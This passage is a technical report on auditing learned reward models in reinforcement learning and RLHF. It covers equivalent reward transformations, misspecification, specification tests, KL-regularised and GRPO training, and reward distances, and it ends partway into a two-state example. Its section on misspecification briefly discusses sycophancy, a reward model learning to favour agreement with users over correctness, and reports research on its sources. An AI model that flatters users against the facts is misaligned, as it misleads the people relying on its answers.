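# Separating harmless reparametrization from real misspecification in learned reward models

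## Reward models, equivalent rewards and misspecification

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a reward function assigns numbers to what happens, and training pushes the system towards behaviour with a high total reward. For many tasks nobody can write that function down, so engineers fit one to human data. This learned function, called a reward model, scores an outcome, a transition or a response, and serves as the objective for training or for selecting among candidates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT and still part of how developers train language models, relies on a reward model.

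A reward model's raw numbers are a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Two reward functions may differ at every point and still produce the same behaviour, or match almost everywhere and produce different behaviour. An auditor has to work out which case applies, usually without a reference reward, meaning one that everyone accepts as the intended reward.

### States, actions and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, an agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a successor state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that transition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, with the discounted return

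G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximizes expected return.

Language models are usually treated as a one-step special case. The prompt x is the starting state, the whole response y is a single action, and the episode then ends, so the return is just the score r(x, y).

### Learning a reward from people

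Demonstrations are one source of data for learning a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward that would explain an expert's recorded actions. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's actions depend on the reward. The simplest assumption is that the expert acts optimally. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses several behavioural models, including Boltzmann rationality, a common softer assumption. Under Boltzmann rationality, the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the action's advantage (its expected return minus the expected return of acting optimally from s) and β sets how reliably the expert avoids bad actions.

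The other main source, and the usual one for language models, is pairwise comparisons. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Labellers choose y₁ 50% of the time when the margin is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. The log odds of preferring y₁ equal the margin.

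To fit the model, one multiplies these probabilities over all recorded choices, which gives the likelihood, and adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the product as large as possible. In practice engineers minimise the negative logarithm, in which each comparison contributes

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A reward margin of 2 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.13, while the same margin in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. In the common design, described by Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear layer on top of a language model maps the model's internal state at the last token to one number.

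Lambert also notes that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Because both responses in a comparison share a prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Reward functions that predict the same data distribution are observationally equivalent, so no amount of that data can distinguish them.

### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

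Three ways of rewriting a reward come up throughout the theory. Positive scaling multiplies it by a constant c > 0:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′)

Every return grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the order of policies stays put. Potential shaping adds a difference in some function Φ of the state:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

S′-redistribution moves reward among the possible successor states of an action while keeping the average, with S′ drawn from the environment's own transition probabilities:

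E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every s and a

If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and the reward is 1 for both, a redistributed reward could be 5 for one and −3 for the other without changing expected returns. Transitions that never occur have no weight in the average, so their rewards can take any value.

Shaping is the least obvious of these, because Φ can be enormous and can vary wildly from state to state. Its effect on a trajectory of n steps is the sum of the added terms, each with its discount:

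[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The last term goes too. Either the trajectory stops in a terminal state, where Φ is zero by convention, or it runs on for ever and γⁿ shrinks the term to nothing (provided Φ is bounded). What remains is

G₂ = G₁ − Φ(s₀)

No policy chooses its own starting state. All policies therefore lose the same amount in expectation, and whichever was best before is best after.

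The result and a partial converse come from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The converse is that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except a positive linear transformation may make a suboptimal policy look best. S′-redistribution does not contradict this because it assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

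In the one-step language-model case, shaping reduces to subtracting Φ(x), a number that depends only on the prompt. This offset does not change the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so the data cannot determine it. In this case, at least, it also does not affect which response is best.

A change of this kind is a harmless reparametrization if it does not affect the behaviour of interest, and rewards that differ only by such changes form an equivalence class. Which changes are harmless depends on what the reward is used for.

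### What an auditor may find

When a learned reward does not match the intended one, or a fitted model does not match the data, the discrepancy may be only a harmless reparametrization. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example on a three-by-three grid. Its "Sparse" and "Dense" rewards look different on a heat map, but Dense is just Sparse after rescaling and shaping, so there is nothing to repair.

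Another possibility is a false assumption about how the data arose. The labellers may have had a good objective in mind, but the algorithm may have inverted the wrong model of how they express it. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future exponentially and are neutral about risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that behavioural science suggests people discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk. Models of comparisons can also make false assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preference cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators who want different things. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, takes up an objection from Knox and colleagues to scoring behaviour by its summed reward. If a task gives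 a reward only at the goal, two clips that stop short of it both sum to zero. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, although most would pick the one that heads towards the goal. *RoDiF* replaces the reward in the formula with the advantage.

Ambiguity and false assumptions are easy to confuse because more data resolves neither. When the problem is ambiguity, the algorithm has the right set of candidate rewards but cannot identify the intended one, whereas a false assumption may exclude the intended reward from the set.

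The labels may also accurately record the wrong objective. For example, a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If labellers do this consistently, and with the noise that Bradley–Terry assumes, the model will fit the labels well. The most closely studied case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users against the facts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

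It is less clear how much of this occurs in real preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded three public datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, with many ties. The largest gaps were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of several open models and concluded that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before training uses any preference labels. A model's flattery is therefore weak evidence that its reward model learned from labels that favor flattery, so an auditor has to examine the labels themselves.

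Both the false assumption and the wrong objective count as misspecification, since no harmless reparametrization removes them. A better model of human choice can fix the false assumption using the existing labels, but fixing the wrong objective requires different labels or different instructions to the people who produce them.

### Why the obvious checks fail

The crudest way to compare two reward functions is to subtract one from the other, but the size of the difference doesn't show whether they lead to the same behavior. Shaping with a potential in the thousands can make the difference huge while leaving the optimal policy unchanged. A tiny difference can also change which action is optimal. If the intended reward gives two actions 1.00 and 0.99 and the learned reward swaps these values, neither is off by more than 0.01, yet the agent takes the wrong action every time. Some reward distances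 remove the harmless differences before comparing, and this report covers them later.

Most benchmarks report accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. Accuracy therefore depends only on the sign of each margin, though the size can matter a good deal. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three outcomes the same way as scores of 0, 1 and 10. Suppose an agent maximizing expected score must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. It will take the certain outcome under the first set of scores and the gamble under the second.

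In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. For a simplified class of policies, they also show that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

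Label noise also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach, and the score doesn't show where that limit is. On pairs with a true margin of 1, labellers who behave exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes will contradict the true reward 27% of the time, so even a perfect reward model scores 73% on those pairs. If the labels reflect the wrong objective, high accuracy shows only that the model learned that objective. Accuracy also predicts training results only loosely. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores were a rough guide to which reward models were weak, but that models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, top-scoring reward models often did not help.

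The remaining method is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues explain why this can mislead in both directions. The policy may behave badly because the training algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, or it may behave well only because the environment happens not to expose a bad one. For example, if a user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks A over C over B, both rankings send the agent to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Two more of their grid rewards, "Path" and "Cliff", share an optimal policy as long as every move goes where the agent intends, so watching an optimal agent there would not reveal the difference between them. On a slippery floor, the best route under Cliff shifts to the top row, where the agent accepts a penalty of 1 to avoid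 risking a fall with a penalty of 4.

### The vocabulary of statistical testing

Much of an audit borrows statistical tools for testing whether a model's assumptions fit its data. The null hypothesis is the claim being tested. For example, a fitted reward model might give the first response a 70% chance of being chosen in each of 1,000 fresh comparisons. The null hypothesis is that these probabilities are right. If they are, labellers should choose the first response about 700 times. Suppose they choose it 660 times.

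A test statistic summarizes the mismatch in one number. A natural choice here is the shortfall of 40 divided by the typical chance fluctuation in such a count, about 14.5, which gives 2.8. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Here it is about 0.006.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once and does not show which of them failed. The 40 missing choices might reflect a bad reward model, but they might equally reflect labellers who copied one another, or an auditor who looked at fifty batches and reported the worst. The p-value of 0.006 is also not the probability that the reward model is right, because the calculation assumes that it is.

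Power is the probability that a test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. If the true rate in the example were 68%, a test that rejects whenever the p-value is below 0.05 would detect the error only about 28% of the time with 1,000 comparisons, and about 99% of the time with 10,000. Passing the test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct. Failing it on a very large sample may not mean much either, because with a million comparisons the test would almost certainly reject a model whose predictions were off by 0.2 percentage points. As Wasserstein and Lazar explain in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.

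A specification test takes the model's own assumptions as the null hypothesis. Hausman (1976), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, gave the idea a general form that compares two estimates of the same quantity. One is as precise as possible if the assumptions hold but biased if they fail, while the other is less precise but unbiased either way. If the assumptions hold, the two estimates should differ only by chance, and the variance of their difference is the variance of the less precise estimate minus that of the more precise one. McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, devised tests for the multinomial logit, a model of choice among several options that reduces to the Bradley–Terry form when there are two.

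All such tests compare a model with its data. If the labels accurately record the wrong objective, a reward model can pass a specification test and still steer a policy toward that objective.

Hausman also insisted on looking at a test's power whenever it does not reject. In the regression version of the test, the discrepancy is a single coefficient with a standard error. A coefficient that is large relative to its standard error points to misspecification, and a small coefficient with a small standard error is some reassurance. If the standard error is large, the test had little chance of detecting misspecification.

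## Deciding which differences are harmless for a given use

Adding 5 to every score that a reward model gives for one prompt doesn't change which response to that prompt scores highest, but it can greatly change which responses are kept when someone filters a dataset for scores above 3. An auditor therefore can't call the change harmless without knowing how the scores will be used.

### Ambiguity and tolerance

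Skalse and colleagues turn this into a condition that an auditor can check. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward and returns the data that this reward would generate in unlimited quantity. For demonstrations, f(R) is the expert's policy. For comparisons, it is the probability of each choice. They treat a use as another function g, which takes a reward and returns whatever someone wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The data source suffices for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

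f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The left side means that R₁ and R₂ are observationally equivalent, so the data cannot distinguish them. The right side means that swapping one for the other changes nothing that matters for the given use. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g when the condition holds. When it fails, an algorithm can fit unlimited data perfectly and still return a reward that gives the wrong result.

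If a data source is too ambiguous for a given use, processing it cannot help. For example, two rewards with the same Q-function, which gives the expected return of each action in each state, also share every policy that anyone could compute from it. Adding a different kind of data can help. Potential shaping changes Q-values, but S′-redistribution does not. S′-redistribution does change the total returns of complete episodes, although some potential shaping leaves them the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever each of two sources can be used to distinguish rewards that the other cannot, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone.

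All of this assumes that the data came from the process f describes. If the assumed model of the human is wrong, the algorithm does not receive f(R), and the condition guarantees nothing.

### What each kind of data or use preserves

The table below gives the main results for a fixed environment and discount rate. "Yes" means the object in the left column stays the same under that column's change to the reward. Rewards for impossible transitions can change without affecting any object in the table.

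| Object | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | Monotone transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Ordering of all policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Boltzmann-rational policy, β fixed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | No | Only if Φ is equal at all starting states | No | No |
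| Noisy comparisons of fragments | No | No | No | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Yes | No | No | In some environments |

Each row can serve as a data source or as a use. To learn whether Boltzmann-rational demonstrations suffice for finding an optimal policy, one checks whether every reward change that leaves the demonstrations unchanged also leaves the same policies optimal. Every such change does, so the demonstrations suffice. An optimal policy does not suffice for finding a Boltzmann-rational one, because some reward changes, such as changes of scale, leave the optimal policy unchanged but alter the Boltzmann-rational policy.

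More changes to a reward preserve its optimal policies than the columns show. Any change does so if it keeps the same actions best in every state, even if it reorders the other actions. Fewer changes preserve the ordering of all policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turn one into the other. They also prove that, outside the trivial case of one state and two actions, every environment has pairs of rewards with the same optimal policies but different orderings. One such pair is the reward of the user who prefers A to B to C and the learned reward that ranks A over C over B. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ordering where possible, because training algorithms in practice often stop short of the optimum, and the ranking of suboptimal policies then matters.

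In the rows for comparisons, the noisy labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with each trajectory's return multiplied by a reliability β as its score. A fragment is any stretch of behaviour, down to a single transition or even an empty one. If labellers compare fragments, shaping shows up in the data, because the potential at the last state no longer drops out of the return. These comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can happen. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the log odds of preferring a single transition to it, divided by β, equal that transition's reward.

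Noiseless comparisons can contain less information about rewards than noisy ones. Suppose three single transitions have rewards 0, 1 and 2, or alternatively 0, 1 and 10. A labeller who never errs ranks them identically in both cases. A noisy labeller with β = 1 prefers the best to the middle one 73% of the time in the first case and 99.97% of the time in the second, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetitions of every comparison, and other kinds of noise need not reveal the size of the gap at all.

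How far a noiseless ranking determines the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with a single state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Doing the better action once has the same return as doing the worse one twice, so a labeller who reports that tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. In another environment, where only one transition has a nonzero reward, any monotone transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero preserves all the rankings. Such a transformation can change the optimal policy when outcomes are uncertain, as in the choice between a certain middle outcome and a gamble. Noiseless comparisons are therefore the only common source in the table that may not be enough to find an optimal policy, even in the environment where the labellers made them.

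### When the environment changes

The average reward that S′-redistribution preserves depends on how likely each successor state is. Change those probabilities and the guarantee disappears.

In the earlier example, an action led to either of two states with equal probability and earned 1 in both. A redistributed reward can be 1 + k for one state and 1 − k for the other, with any k, since the average is still 1. Now suppose that in deployment the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The expected reward becomes

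0.6(1 + k) + 0.4(1 − k) = 1 + 0.2k

The action is worth −9 when k = −50 and 11 when k = 50, but demonstrations from the training environment would look the same in both cases.

The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. For any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target values for state–action pairs, some S′-redistribution of the true reward is harmless under the training dynamics but gives every pair whose transition probabilities have changed exactly its target value under the new dynamics. The proof treats the rewards for the possible successors of one such state and action as unknowns. Keeping the old average gives one linear equation, and hitting the target under the new probabilities gives another. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a common solution.

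A small change in the dynamics can do as much damage as a large one if the redistribution is larger, and training data put no limit on the redistribution's size. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the expected reward in the example is 1 + 0.02k, and k = −500 again brings it to −9. Skalse and Abate confirm that a data source that hides S′-redistribution cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under any other dynamics, however similar.

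They prove a matching result for the discount rate. Shaping at the training rate γ₁ cancels along a trajectory only if the new agent also discounts at γ₁. If it discounts at γ₂, the terms that remain are

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The bracketed term depends on where the agent goes, so the potential acts as a reward for visiting some states and avoiding others. A small gap between the discount rates again doesn't make the difference harmless, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

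These are worst cases. A real algorithm won't necessarily choose rewards of 51 and −49 when 1 and 1 fit equally well, and most algorithms favour simpler or smaller functions. But the transfer then depends on that preference, and we cannot tell from the data whether it is the right one.

Auditors can check for several features that reduce the problem. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every transition that was possible in training, so redistribution matters only if deployment makes new transitions possible. Data from several environments also help, because each new set of transition probabilities adds an equation the reward must satisfy. A designer can rule out S′-redistribution by making the reward depend only on the state and action, but as Skalse and colleagues note, this assumes that the intended reward ignores the successor state. Some shaping usually survives this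 restriction, and a potential written into state–action rewards for one set of dynamics may not cancel under another.

When a language model's response is treated as a single step, the episode ends immediately and the score r(x, y) does not depend on a successor state. Reward redistribution and changes of discount rate are therefore irrelevant. Shifts, changes of scale and monotone transformations are still possible, and their effect depends on how a developer uses the scores.

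### The KL-regularised optimum

Developers rarely train a language model to maximize its score alone. The standard objective also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β now sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β holds the policy close to the reference. (In the Boltzmann-rational formula a large β had the opposite effect, and made behaviour follow the reward more closely.)

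This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Both terms are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the task into minimizing

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Next, define Z(x) as the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses to the prompt. Dividing each term of that sum by Z(x) gives numbers that add up to 1, which makes them a probability distribution. Call it π*. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) rewrites the quantity to minimize as

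KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes Z(x):

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on the margin and β.

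### Shifts, rescaling and monotone transformations

Suppose the reference model produces two responses with equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better response probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the margin at 1 and the probability unchanged. Tripling the original scores raises the margin to 3 and the probability to about 0.95.

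*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that a reward shift that depends only on the prompt is harmless for this use. Bradley–Terry comparisons within prompts leave only such shifts undetermined, so f ≤ g holds and the comparisons are sufficient.

Rescaling is harmless only if β changes by the same factor. With scores of 3 and 0 and β = 3, the probability is back to 0.73. The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward model depends on how consistent its labellers are. If they choose the better of the two responses 73% of the time, the fitted margin is 1. A more careful team with the same objective might choose it 95% of the time, which would give a fitted margin of 3. Neither reward model is wrong about what the labellers want, but a developer who swaps one for the other and keeps β at 1 gets a noticeably different policy. Similarly, Skalse and Abate show that if an algorithm learning from demonstrations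 assumes the wrong reliability for a Boltzmann-rational expert, the learned reward still orders policies correctly and differs only in scale.

Retuning β can correct a reward model's scale only when the scale factor is the same for all prompts. If the model's reward margins are three times too large on medical prompts but correct on poetry prompts, no single β is right for both.

A monotone transformation keeps the order of the scores but may stretch some gaps more than others. This is harmless in best-of-n selection, where a model generates n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, because only the order matters. It can change the KL-regularised optimum, which also depends on the size of the gaps. With three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while scores of 0, 1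 and 10 give the highest-scoring response a probability above 0.999.

Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so it can be any monotone transformation of the true reward. This is right for best-of-n but too permissive for later optimisation in general, since the two sets of scores above rank the three responses identically yet lead to different optimal policies. The rule becomes more accurate as the penalty weakens, and at β = 0.1 both sets of scores give the best response a probability above 0.9999. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a version of this for rewards based on where a response falls in the distribution of the reference model's scores. For the family of transformations it considers, the divergence between the resulting optimal policies shrinks in proportion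 to β as β approaches zero.

### Rewards hidden in a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* also gives its name to a training method, DPO, that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels from every margin, so DPO drops it and uses the remaining log ratio as its reward. This picks the member of each equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1. In the example with two responses, the scores 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62. An auditor who subtracts a DPO model's implicit rewards from those of an ordinary reward model will find an offset on almost every prompt. The offset does not affect the optimal policy, and canonicalisation removes it.

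The same freedom exists within a response. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state. The equivalence class then widens from shifts per prompt to potential shaping, where the potential can take a different value after every token. All rewards in the class have the same optimal policy and the same preferences, provided that labellers compare complete responses to the same prompt. Shaping can therefore move the penalty for a mistake to a token several words later without changing the optimal policy or the preferences, so a penalty on an unexpected token is not, by itself, evidence of misspecification. If labellers compared unfinished responses, the potential at the cut-off would affect the comparison, as it does with fragments, and shaping could change the preferences.

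### When a prompt-only shift matters

Some uses compare scores across prompts. The most common is filtering, in which developers score a large collection of responses and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. A shift that raises all the scores for one prompt can then lead developers to keep weak responses to that prompt and discard better responses to other prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect of removing these shifts on the assumption that they are harmless. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers kept each model's top 30% of the whole pool, or 454 responses. They then subtracted from each score the model's mean score on twelve other responses to the same prompt and selected again. This left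 the rankings within each prompt unchanged, so best-of-n selection and pairwise accuracy could not change.

The selected set got worse for all six models. Its mean rating started between 3.20 and 3.33 and fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Random selection would give a mean of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Between 23% and 50% of the selected responses changed. With two versions of Claude acting as judges, the mean rating fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points. The pattern mostly held on a summarization dataset and an instruction-following test, though one reward model showed no clear loss on the summaries.

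Part of the explanation is that some HelpSteer prompts drew better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. Subtracting each prompt's mean removed that information. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and it is surprising that their scores contained this information, because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the level of each prompt completely free. Yet these three lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points, at least as much as most of the models trained on ratings. When a data source is too ambiguous for a use, a network trained on it may still give useful scores because of its architecture and training history, but the data don't guarantee this. An auditor has to measure whether it does, since another network that fits the data equally well could give different scores.

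Training on ratings constrains the level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models whose loss included the correct mean rating of each prompt, and others whose loss ignored it. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without the mean ranked pairs within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But the responses they selected from a pool across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower, so accuracy on pairs would have favoured the worse model for that use.

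Using a fixed threshold is even riskier. Thresholds that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset with different responses and raters, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality, but nobody could tell how much from the scores alone. It is also unclear how much any of this affects the policies trained on the filtered data. The researchers detected no difference between policies trained on data filtered with and without the subtraction.

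Combining several reward models can also make prompt-only shifts matter. Suppose that model A scores two responses 2 and 0, while model B scores them 0 and 1. A cautious developer uses the lower of the two scores for each response, so the responses tie at 0. If 10 is added to both of B's scores, A's scores are the lower ones and the first response wins by 2 to 0. If 10 is instead subtracted from B's original scores, B's scores are the lower ones and the second response wins by −9 to −10. B scores the second response 1 point higher in all three versions, so its comparison data cannot distinguish them.

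*Helping or Herding?* (2023) identifies this problem for the median as well as the minimum. It adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model towards a common level. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same penalty to keep the members of an ensemble from drifting apart. *MPO* (2025) combines rewards for different objectives by improving the worst of them. In the extreme case it describes, one reward is lower than all the others on every response, and the optimal policy depends largely on that reward. *MPO* normalizes each reward separately for each prompt before combining them.

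Averaging avoids the problem with shifts, because adding 10 to B's scores raises both responses' averages by 5, but it is sensitive to scale. With the original scores, the first response wins with an average of 1 against 0.5. Tripling B's scores raises the second response's average to 1.5 and leaves the first's at 1, so the second wins.

### What per-prompt normalisation removes

Some training algorithms remove harmless differences themselves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced and others now use widely, samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each score with an advantage:

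Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO subtracts the mean reward across a prompt's sampled responses, which cancels any shift that depends only on the prompt. It then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any positive factor, even one that varies by prompt. The reward model that exaggerates margins on medical prompts would therefore be harmless under GRPO, although it distorts the KL-regularised optimum.

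GRPO's group normalization usually doesn't remove the effect of a monotone transformation. In a group of three, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so the middle response goes from neutral to discouraged. But Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two, the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order counts.

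They also show that GRPO does not, in general, lead to the KL-regularised optimum. Its stationary policies, which further training would leave unchanged, combine the reward with the reference model by a different formula. This is partly because of the normalisation and partly because GRPO's penalty is effectively the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

The difference can be large when scores are close. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, training with groups of two at β = 1 has a stationary policy that gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.71, whether the margin is 3, 1 or 0.01. The KL-regularised optimum gives it 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50 for the same margins. At β = 0.04, a default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a popular training library, the stationary probability is 0.98 for every margin, while the KL-regularised optimum for a margin of 0.01 is 0.56.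 If the reward model has put two nearly equal responses in the wrong order, normalisation magnifies a mistake that would have had almost no effect under the standard objective.

Division by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt contributes to training. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with eight responses in the group. If four are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. Lambert describes the dispute over whether this is desirable. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason. But the model may have most to learn from a hard problem with a single correct answer. Under Dr. GRPO, the two advantages are 0.5 and 0.875. Shifts in the reward still cancel, but rescaling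 it matters again unless β changes with it.

This normalisation acts on the total reward, so if a developer adds several rewards together first, GRPO does not change their relative scales. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem when combining pass-or-fail checks, worth 0 or 1, with a reward model's unbounded scores. Before GRPO begins, it measures the distribution of each reward on the starting model's responses. It uses these measurements to convert the rewards to a common scale and keeps the conversion fixed throughout training.

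The training recipe is therefore as important to an auditor as the reward model. The following table applies to language-model rewards. The monotone transformation is strictly increasing and the same for all prompts. In the last two rows, each change affects only one of the models being combined.

| Use | Shift that depends only on the prompt | Multiplying all scores by one positive constant | Monotone transformation |
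|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| KL-regularised optimum | Harmless | Harmless only if β changes by the same factor | Changes the policy |
| GRPO, groups of two | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| GRPO, larger groups | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the policy |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Harmless | Harmless only if β changes by the same factor | Can change the policy |
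| Keeping the top share of a pool across prompts | Can change the selection | Harmless | Harmless |
| Keeping everything above a fixed score | Can change the selection | Harmless only if the threshold changes too | Harmless only if the threshold changes too |
| Best-of-n by the average of several reward models | Harmless | Can change the selection | Can change the selection |
| Best-of-n by the minimum of several reward models | Can change the selection | Can change the selection | Can change the selection |

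## Comparing a learned reward with a reference reward

An auditor with a reference reward can measure its distance from a learned reward in three steps. First, canonicalisation replaces each reward with a fixed representative of its equivalence class, so rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. Next, normalisation divides each result by its size to remove differences in scale. Finally, the auditor measures the distance between the two normalised rewards.

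References exist mainly in benchmarks, where the designers wrote the true reward themselves. If the true reward exists but is impractical to query often, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it a limited number of times, fitting a proxy, and comparing learned rewards with the proxy. This works because the distances obey the triangle inequality. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. Such a distance is called a pseudometric because different rewards can have a distance of zero.

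### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, A and B. In each state the agent can stay or go to the other one, every move succeeds, and γ = 0.5. The table gives a reference reward and two candidates.

| Reward | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
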